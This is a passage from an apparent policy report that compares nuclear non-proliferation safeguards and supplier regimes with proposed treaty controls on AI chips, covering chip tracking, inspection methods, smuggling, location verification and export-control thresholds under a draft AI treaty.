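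Giving researchers a reason to stay may be more effective. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. One proposal is to fund safer research jobs for former AI developers.

Help with safety can also be help with capability. After 2001, American officials considered giving Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons, but one objection was that this might breach Article I of the NPT. Sharing a test of whether a model can design a pathogen raises a similar concern, because a developer could use the same questions and automatic scoring to train a model to design pathogens better. Sharing the results and a description of how testers obtained them should normally be lawful, but sharing material that a laboratory could use directly for training needs more caution. The MIRI draft lets the technical body exempt safety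 evaluations from the training limits, but its Article VIII has no matching exemption for research.

The last case is a hosted model that does AI research for a foreign customer. Suppose a laboratory in a non-party state uses an American company's model to design and test better training algorithms. Even if no employee of the company gives any advice, the company should count as assisting the laboratory, because it chose to provide the service and could have refused. "Controlled tools" in Article VIII.4 might cover the model, but the draft does not define the phrase.

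A knowledge standard would be too weak for this company, since nobody there reads most of the requests. The company should have to use automatic monitoring to look for signs of banned research and check the identity of its largest customers. Testers would also have to reassess how much each new generation of models can contribute to such research.

### Vagueness, chilled research and free speech

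During the 2017 negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Casey-Maslen, the Netherlands asked for definitions of "assist", "encourage" and "induce", and Singapore called the provision containing them "not clear". States can also try to interpret a duty not to assist narrowly. When Australia joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which has a similar clause, it declared that "assist" meant only "actual and direct physical participation" in banned activities. In an AI treaty, funding and most teaching would not be assistance under that reading.

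Drafters can reduce the vagueness with examples and advance rulings. The ICRC lists activities that would normally count as assistance under the 2017 treaty, such as financing weapons production, and others that would not, such as transferring nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the MIRI draft, researchers may ask the Research Controls division whether a project is restricted. This option would be more useful if the division had to answer by a deadline and researchers could rely on the answer. Someone whose project is suddenly banned should have time to wind it down without penalty.

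Even clear rules would harm science. Researchers facing heavy penalties would probably avoid any work close to what is banned, and might abandon lawful safety research that also makes models more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary because limits on computation would gradually lose their effect. The table of efficiency gains supports their argument if the models are dangerous enough. A weaker treaty could instead lower the computation limits every year, but the limits would eventually apply to ordinary consumer computers.

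The free-speech objection is strongest against the ban on publishing, weaker against the ban on teaching and advice, and weakest against the ban on funding or supplying chips. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that forbids giving designated terrorist groups training or expert advice, even for peaceful aims. The law applied only to people who knew what kind of group they were helping, and it did not restrict independent speech. An AI treaty could follow this model by naming the laboratories that are violating it and banning direct help to them. Those laboratories could still use published methods, but the ban would be much easier to defend in court.

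A ban on publication would revive the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case of 1979 left open. The US government sought to stop the magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen (lawyers call this "born secret"). That March, a federal judge temporarily barred publication because he feared that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The order held for about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere.

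Scher and colleagues present this secrecy law as a precedent for Article VIII. The *Progressive* case shows that an American court may restrain publication, at least for a time, if it thinks the danger is great enough. It also shows that a restraint achieves little once several people can work out the same information. This problem would be greater for AI training methods, which thousands of people already understand well enough to improve.

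## Supplying chips only under safeguards

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike training methods, which can spread through conversation. An AI treaty could therefore treat chips as the NPT treats uranium and reactors, allowing their sale only if inspectors can track them.

Article III.2 of the NPT allows supply on the condition that safeguards apply to the nuclear material, and UNODA's text of the article sets no limit on how much a supplier may then sell.

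The MIRI draft works similarly, although Scher and colleagues omit the condition when they cite the article. Member states may buy AI chips if they accept inspection of every large group of chips they run.

### From one reactor to the whole country

Article III.1 requires safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty. The scope of inspections is therefore mainly an issue for sales to states outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. If a supplier sells one of them a reactor, inspectors could monitor only that reactor and its fuel (item-specific safeguards) or every nuclear activity in the country (full-scope safeguards).

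Some early nuclear sales had no safeguards. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), Canada supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two governments agreed on it before the IAEA existed.

After the NPT entered into force, supplier states formed the Zangger Committee to work out what Article III.2 required. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993) describes the conditions the committee published in 1974 for exports to states outside the treaty. The buyer had to promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosion, accept safeguards on the item and on nuclear material produced with it, and impose the same conditions if it resold the item. Because these safeguards were item-specific, the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme could stay closed to inspection.

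India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using technology that Canada and the United States had provided. The United States then brought together seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union and France, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not joined the NPT and would not work through a committee tied to it.

The group agreed on a trigger list and on restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Canada, Britain and the United States also wanted full-scope safeguards, but France refused. Stewart found in the archives that British officials considered a compromise called "contamination" in August 1975, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. The compromise failed too, and the guidelines the group published in 1978 did not require full-scope safeguards.

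The group then did not meet for more than thirteen years. Canada adopted the stricter condition on its own in 1976, as did the United States in 1978, but Germany waited until 1990. Strulak, who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames the commercial interests of the suppliers that held out. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled goods with both civil and nuclear uses, but because the suppliers had no working forum, they took several years to coordinate controls on them.

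The group began meeting again in 1991 because of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and it had put much of its effort into buying unlisted goods and using them to make items on the trigger list. In 1992 the group adopted controls on about 65 such goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply to any non-nuclear-weapon state. NPT parties endorsed the condition in 1995. However, according to its paper for the NPT Review Conference (2005), the Zangger Committee still asked non-parties only for item-specific safeguards and was discussing whether to require more.

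Even full-scope safeguards do not guarantee a sale. Under a principle the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1994, a supplier must also be satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to proliferation, as the group explains in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the United States of America* (IAEA, 2012).

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. Its *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell listed items to India for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, while India's military facilities stay closed. India had promised to separate its civil and military facilities, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The Indian foreign ministry, in a statement on the website of the Embassy of India (2008), welcomed a "clean waiver" that would help meet the country's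 energy needs.

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, objected that the deal with India violated Article I of the NPT and the 1995 commitment. The waiver covers only peaceful supply, but a country that can import uranium for its power stations can keep more of its own for bombs, and the Article I charge depends on this indirect effect. The conflict with the 1995 commitment is clearer, because India did not accept safeguards on all its facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had required such safeguards for sixteen years before it waived the rule for India, a large buyer with American support.

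### Inspecting the chips or the country

An AI treaty that allowed sales to non-parties would face the same choice. Suppose a country outside the treaty has 5,000 H100-equivalents of its own and wants to import 20,000 more. With item-specific safeguards, inspectors would watch only the imported chips. The government could move its hospitals' and banks' work onto those chips without violating the safeguards, which would free its own 5,000 for training. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, the 5,000 would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days.

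Full-scope safeguards would cover both sets of chips, but it is harder to get governments to agree to them, because a government may not want foreign inspectors in a data centre that its army uses. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared clusters, whereas under item-specific safeguards they can start from the supplier's delivery records.

The British contamination idea is a middle course. A data centre that installed even one supplied chip would have to open all its machines to inspection. This would stop companies from mixing inspected and uninspected chips in one building, but a government could still keep its own chips uninspected elsewhere.

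Nuclear suppliers can also follow what a reactor produces, since the plutonium stays under safeguards wherever it goes. The corresponding product of a chip is a trained model, and safeguards cannot follow every copy of a file. Inspectors therefore have to catch forbidden training while it is happening, which makes full-scope safeguards the better choice for a treaty that tries to prevent such training. A clause based on Article III.2 could read:

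> No Party shall supply AI chips, or equipment for making them, to any State or to anyone in its jurisdiction, unless every cluster in that State above the size in Annex C is open to inspection, whoever made its chips. The recipient State shall accept inspection for as long as the supplied items can operate, even if it leaves this Treaty.

The second sentence is necessary because a chip depends less on its supplier than a reactor does. Most power reactors need new fuel every year or two, so a supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer expels the inspectors. Chips keep working for years with only electricity and occasional repairs. Because a government might still break its promise, the MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among the possible safeguards.

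### A sale under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft requires full-scope inspection of its parties and normally bars them from supplying chips to anyone else. If France and the United States had both joined, for example, the bar would not apply to a French company's order of 2,000 AI chips from an American one, and France would be subject to full-scope inspection.

Under Article VI, tracking starts during manufacture, with the coalition's technical body coordinating monitoring of the plants that make the processors and their memory, and of testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The technical body must also authorise and track the sale, but approval is presumed because both countries are parties.

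Under Article V, the governments must then give at least 14 days' notice before the chips move, and the technical body must approve the move. Inspectors may watch it, and both governments coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. The notice rule also applies to moves within one country, for example if the French company later moves the chips from Paris to Lyon.

The company installs the chips in a declared facility, because parties may not keep clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. France records their location, type, quantity and serial numbers in a register, which it updates at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, so an owner can't report working chips as scrap and sell them.

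The draft is less clear about small purchases. Article V lets unmonitored groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities. Article VI requires tracking of all new AI chips until they are installed in a declared cluster, which seems to rule out selling eight new chips to a university department. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they want to limit the effect on small users.

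If the French company wanted chipmaking machines, the presumption of approval would not apply. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree by consensus after assessing whether France might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then withdrew could make new chips for much longer.

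By default, the technical body will refuse both chips and equipment to a buyer in a non-party. The draft does not specify what could justify an exception, and Article I is stricter, stating that non-parties "are denied such access". A drafter who wanted exceptions could use the supply clause above, which would allow supply to a non-party that opened all its large clusters.

These rules cover new sales. For chips already in use, each party has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its large clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Full-scope inspection would therefore be least reliable for small clusters.

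### Where a chip is and what it computes

Nuclear inspectors mainly need to know where the material is and how much there is. Chip inspectors need to know both where the chips are and what they are used for, because a correctly declared chip that has not moved for a year could have been used all that time to train a forbidden model.

Inspectors could try to account for computation as the IAEA accounts for uranium. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s can perform about 8.6 × 10^22 operations a day. If the operator's records account for only 60 per cent of that, the rest could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. But the operator could claim that the chips had been idle, and unused computation, unlike unused uranium, leaves nothing to count. Inspectors would need another measurement, such as electricity use, to check the claim.

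Chip inspectors would also have much less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. A cluster of 75,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under four hours, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent. Article VII of the MIRI draft therefore requires continuous verification at every declared cluster. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must verify that they stay off.

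One way to separate training from ordinary use is to limit the connections between servers. In standard large-scale training, groups of chips exchange updates to the weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes. A connection of 3,200 gigabits per second carries it in half a second, but a 25-gigabit connection takes 64 seconds, during which the chips are mostly idle. Answering users' questions can require far less traffic between servers.

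This method is known to be weak against training in which chips rarely communicate. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a training method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips communicate only once every 500 steps, so a 64-second delay each time matters little. The MIRI draft restricts research on decentralised training to address this, but methods that are already public would remain known. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends one stage producing many answers before it learns from the best ones.

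Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare each task, and then rerun randomly chosen segments of those tasks on chips the inspectors trust. If the operator has falsified 1 per cent of the declared segments, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified segment, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. The same program can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors need a tolerance that a cheat can't exploit. Reruns also miss tasks that the operator never declared, so inspectors need the capacity accounts as well.

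| Method | What inspectors learn | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips are in the declared place | No evidence about computation or hidden chips | Available; the IAEA uses seals and cameras |
| Power, heat and network measurements | How hard the chips are working, and some signs of training | Operators may disguise training | Sensors exist, but telling tasks apart needs testing |
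| Slow connections between servers | Whether the hardware allows standard large-scale training | Training methods that need little communication | Possible now with physical access |
| Declarations and reruns | Whether declared work is genuine | Needs access to code and data | Needs development for use between rival states |
| Controls built into chips | What a chip is doing, possibly from a distance | Security flaws | Partial versions in months; strong ones in years |

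A 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to build controls into chips that could withstand a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues use this estimate and did not shorten it, because they saw little progress in the year after the report. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

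Mauricio Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including chip security features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or tested. A treaty signed in 2026 would have to start with on-site inspectors, and chips would have to sit idle wherever monitoring was inadequate.

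### American licences and Chinese buyers

American export licences already attach conditions to AI chips, though these are usually weaker than nuclear safeguards. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided their operators accepted on-site reviews by American officials. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. These arrangements resemble Article III.2, except that the supplier's own government sets and checks the conditions.

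Sales to China followed different rules. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use;
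- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance and screening procedures;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips;
- a 25 per cent tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States.

The conditions on this list limit how many chips China gets and screen who buys them, but none of them gives inspectors access to the chips after delivery or shows what the buyers compute.

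Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would equal more than 40 per cent of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* points out that Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025.

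Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of the approved chips were still negligible in July. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and in November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. However, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

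Just after the United States tightened its rules on data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). By late November, China had approvals for hundreds of thousands of chips, but no new shipments from Nvidia and no inspection agreement with the United States.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

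Chip smugglers evade every condition of supply. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with a scheme that had sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through other countries. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which included ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 H200s. The next month prosecutors described a second network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

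At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. The two cases together account for less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China, and are also far below its lower bound.

Licence applications can also hide the real buyer. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said two intermediaries in Nvidia's planned China sales were suspected smuggling fronts. Reporters had found largely empty offices at the companies' addresses. This does not prove that either company smuggled anything, but a visit before approval would have raised the suspicion sooner.

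Location verification would let a supplier check where a chip is after delivery. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

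The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to respond from another machine. It also needs a nearby server, and a chip that doesn't respond may be stolen, broken or offline. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled American chips. Buyers may resist such measures. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and cited American proposals to track chips.

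Under an AI treaty, location checks would help detect diverted chips between inspections. Inspections would still be needed, because a chip in the right building can run a forbidden task.

### Objections from buyers and chip owners

Developing countries called the Nuclear Suppliers Group a cartel, and some of its members worried in the 1970s about looking like one. The group replies, in an account circulated by the IAEA, that each government decides on its own licences and that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. Common supply conditions also stop a supplier from winning orders by asking for weaker safeguards.

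The same reply doesn't work for the MIRI draft. Its technical body authorises every sale, both founding members of the Executive Council have a veto, and the Council may limit yearly world production of AI chips. The two governments could use these powers to protect their own companies. NPT Article III.3 requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic development, but Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft have no similar rule. Drafters could add one, with published criteria for refusal, a deadline for each decision and an appeal to people neither government appoints.

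Leaving decisions to each supplier also has problems. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had pressed staff to speed up approvals. An international body would at least let other governments see such pressure.

Supply conditions also do not cover chips that a country makes for itself. Refusing to sell can encourage domestic production, as Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued about China. The MIRI draft addresses this among its parties by having their factories monitored as well as their imports. For non-parties, it relies on the small number of suppliers in the chip supply chain. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. The team believes that no outside country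 could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all joined.

That reply is strong for now, but it depends on China joining, since Chinese industry could otherwise supply other non-parties without inspections. A state might also try to make controlled items from uncontrolled ones, as Iraq did. If tracking production proved impossible, Scher and colleagues and the notes to the draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mention the more drastic alternative of banning the production of new AI chips.

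Protecting trade secrets is a more immediate problem for companies. An inspector who reruns a training task may see the code, data and weights, and under the MIRI draft the inspectors include representatives of a rival power. Nuclear inspectors also see trade secrets, but a centrifuge design is harder to carry away than a computer file.

Inspectors can learn a lot without reading files. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant but could not enter the plant. Power meters and network sensors at a data centre could work similarly. For reruns, the owner and the inspectors could jointly build a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match. Both sides would have to trust the machine, and engineers would have to show that it leaks no other information.

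The MIRI draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites. This would protect military secrets, but it would also give a government that wanted to hide a training run a reason to put it at one of those sites. Drafters could let a state choose between giving inspectors full access to a sensitive site and keeping the chips there on slow connections, which would make it harder to train large models.

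## Writing the list of controlled chips and equipment

Customs officers can't enforce a rule on AI chips unless they know which chips it covers. Article III.2 of the NPT covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for work with fissionable material but does not list that equipment.

Fifteen states that sold nuclear goods or expected to do so met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to define the phrase, according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2015). The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after Claude Zangger, the Swiss professor who chaired the meetings. According to the committee's *History*, the states also wanted to agree on export conditions that kept commercial competition fair. Otherwise, a supplier with a shorter list could have sold some items without safeguards while its competitors had to require safeguards on the same items.

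The committee's members agreed that its decisions would not legally bind them, as the US State Department's International Information Programs office notes. In 1974 the IAEA published the result as INFCIRC/209, an information circular with one memorandum on nuclear material and another on equipment.

### How a nuclear entry works

The 1974 entry on zirconium tubes covered those "especially designed or prepared" for use in a reactor, with less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium by weight, in quantities above 500 kilograms a year. Reactor builders put fuel in zirconium tubes because the metal absorbs few neutrons, but natural zirconium contains a few per cent of hafnium, which absorbs many. Removing the hafnium is expensive and few other buyers need it done, so a low hafnium content is good evidence that the tubes are for a reactor.

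The Zangger Committee describes the entries as "illustrative examples", so equipment missing from the list can still fall under Article III.2. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the committee has updated the list substantially since 1974 but still asks whether an item is specially designed or prepared.

The committee's members can change the list without amending the NPT. They agree on a new text by consensus, and each government then writes to the IAEA that it will apply the text. The IAEA circulates these letters to all its member states. The first full revision came in 1990, sixteen years after the list was published, and a list of AI chips would need revising much sooner than that. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* attributes the 1990 revision to developments in nuclear technology.

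The phrase "especially designed or prepared" does not work for goods with many uses. Maraging steel, a very strong alloy, goes into centrifuge rotors, rocket casings and golf clubs, so a seller can truthfully say that it was not made for any one of them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's separate list for such goods, adopted in 1992, therefore defines them mostly by performance. It now covers maraging steel capable of a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at room temperature.

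### Defining AI chips by purpose or performance

An AI treaty could use either technique. A definition by purpose would cover chips "especially designed or prepared" for AI. In 2012, that definition would have missed the two Nvidia video-game cards that researchers at the University of Toronto used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the present AI boom.

A definition by performance would cover gaming cards too, but it would go out of date as ordinary chips became faster. In 1996 the United States began requiring a licence to sell computers rated above 7 billion theoretical operations a second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and India. By early 2002 it had raised the limit to 190 billion because ordinary business machines kept exceeding it.

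In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define AI chips mainly by purpose, as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and leave the precise definition to an annex. The term may also include other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. This would cover the gaming graphics cards used to train AlexNet, but it could also cover most other graphics cards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so for groups of chips they measure total computing capacity instead.

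AI chips have physical features that reveal their purpose, much as low hafnium content does for zirconium. The notes to the draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mention specialised parts for multiplying matrices and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data very quickly. The memory is probably the better sign, because many phone and laptop chips now have matrix parts too.

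The MIRI draft's other hardware definitions are very broad. It defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes the main processor of any recent smartphone. Under Article VI, parties may sell such chips to non-parties only if the coalition's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The body would presumably issue a general permission for phones, but the draft does not mention one.

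"AI chip manufacturing equipment" means equipment "used to" fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, so it is unclear whether a new lithography machine counts before anyone has made an AI chip with it. The entry on maraging steel uses "capable of", which would be clearer here.

### One H100-equivalent and sixteen of them

The MIRI draft measures computing capacity in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score taken from American export rules:

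> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so the score is the same.

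A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips count together if they are in the same place, their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or they are networked to work on the same task. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore just within the limit, but a single eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200, which has about 36,000 TPP per chip, is over it.

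Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly because of the training times given earlier. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold, and about two years for 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore reach the first threshold, but reaching the second would be impractical.

The two-year figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Some newer chips can also use 4-bit arithmetic, which allows twice as many operations for the same TPP score. A cluster of these chips just within the limit could perform 10^24 operations in one year. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in a 4-bit format. Drafters could solve the problem by basing the cluster limit on the fastest format in which a chip can train a model.

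### The American entries

The United States has the most detailed public list of controlled AI hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current tests for chips, which use both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The density test stops makers from avoiding the TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones.

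The lithography tests come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). High-bandwidth memory became a controlled item in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. Morrison Foerster's list of changes for the November 2026 rule includes no new numbers for any of the chip entries.

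| Item | Entry | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, upper tier | 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| AI chips, lower tier | 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3A090.c | More than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
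| Computers and servers | 4A090 | Contains a chip from either tier |
| Lithography machines | 3B001.f | Light of a wavelength below 193 nanometres; or longer wavelengths, if the machine can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align layers to within 2.4 nanometres |

The entry for computers stops sellers from avoiding the chip entries by shipping the chips inside servers. A server with strong encryption might otherwise be classified under the encryption entries, so those entries have extra paragraphs, marked ".z", for products that also meet the AI tests.

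The American chip entries also contain a purpose test. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. This exemption covers most gaming cards, but it depends partly on how the maker markets the chip.

The November rule added a limit for data centres that serve customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The chips in such a data centre need a licence if the capacity available to those customers exceeds 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, that much capacity could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The American limit is 47 times the MIRI draft's cluster threshold, though the draft counts every chip in the cluster.

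Both texts also have to prevent an operator from splitting a cluster between buildings. The American rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The draft's bandwidth figure is easier to measure, but an operator could stay under it by connecting its servers at 24 gigabits a second. The draft therefore also has a separate test for chips that work together on a task.

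### Chips built to fit under the limits

In October 2022 the United States controlled exports of chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing speed but a slower connection to other chips. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which the rule also did not cover when Nvidia designed it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

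The bureau dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia designed new chips to fit the new limits.

| Chip | Limits it avoided | Its figures |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | TPP 4,800 together with 600 GB/s between chips | 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| H800 | The same | About 15,800 and 400 GB/s |
| H20 | TPP 2,400; density 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 |
| RTX 4090D (gaming card) | TPP 4,800 for chips not meant for data centres | About 4,700 |

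The H20 is only about 1 per cent below its TPP limit. Its processing speed is about 15 per cent of an H100's, but its memory is larger and faster, which matters more when a model is answering questions than when it is being trained. The listed limit failed to cover the H20, so in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the chip needed a licence, using its power to control individual products this way.

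The H20 also shows a weakness in the MIRI draft's cluster threshold, which counts only processing speed. A cluster of 107 H20s has 253,376 TPP, just within the limit, but about eight times as much memory as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues reply that memory matters less than processing speed. That is reasonable for ordinary training, but reinforcement learning relies heavily on generating answers, so a second limit on total memory would be sensible.

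Governments can also set limits so that products they want companies to sell fall below them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales in China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gives as an example AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Every government with a chip industry would have the same reason to press for limits on an international list that suit its own companies.

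A threshold far below current products is harder to design around. A stack of HBM3, a common type of high-bandwidth memory, delivers about 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, more than three times the American limit. A maker would have to give up most of the memory's advantage to escape control.

### Why nuclear thresholds last longer

The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more).

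These figures have lasted for decades because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and no discovery is likely to change that minimum much. The amount does depend somewhat on the designer's skill. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a good designer needs much less and that the agency should cut its figures about eightfold. But even they proposed a single correction, after which the figures could stay the same.

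A chip threshold has no such physical minimum. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods keep improving threefold each year, the size of the clusters that inspectors must monitor will shrink by two-thirds each year. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. After about three and a half years, it would equal one RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022. If methods improved 1.8 times a year, the slowest rate in the estimates discussed earlier, the limit would reach that level in about six and a half years.

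Faster consumer chips create the opposite pressure, to raise the threshold, because a fixed one covers more and more ordinary products. The United States raised its old computer limits for this reason. In an AI treaty, raising the threshold would spare consumers but allow larger hidden training runs, while lowering it would bring inspectors into people's homes. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this choice by restricting research into better training methods. If those restrictions worked, the cluster threshold could last almost as well as the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards.

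### What an AI schedule could contain

An AI treaty could put its list in a schedule, separate from the main text, so that parties could revise it more easily. The list should define finished chips by their performance, because makers can freely change a chip's stated purpose. Defining items by purpose works better for specialised machine parts, such as a mirror for an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which has practically no other use.

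| Part | Items covered | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 or with high-bandwidth memory attached, except small consumer purchases | Performance and physical features |
| Memory | Stacks above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre | Performance |
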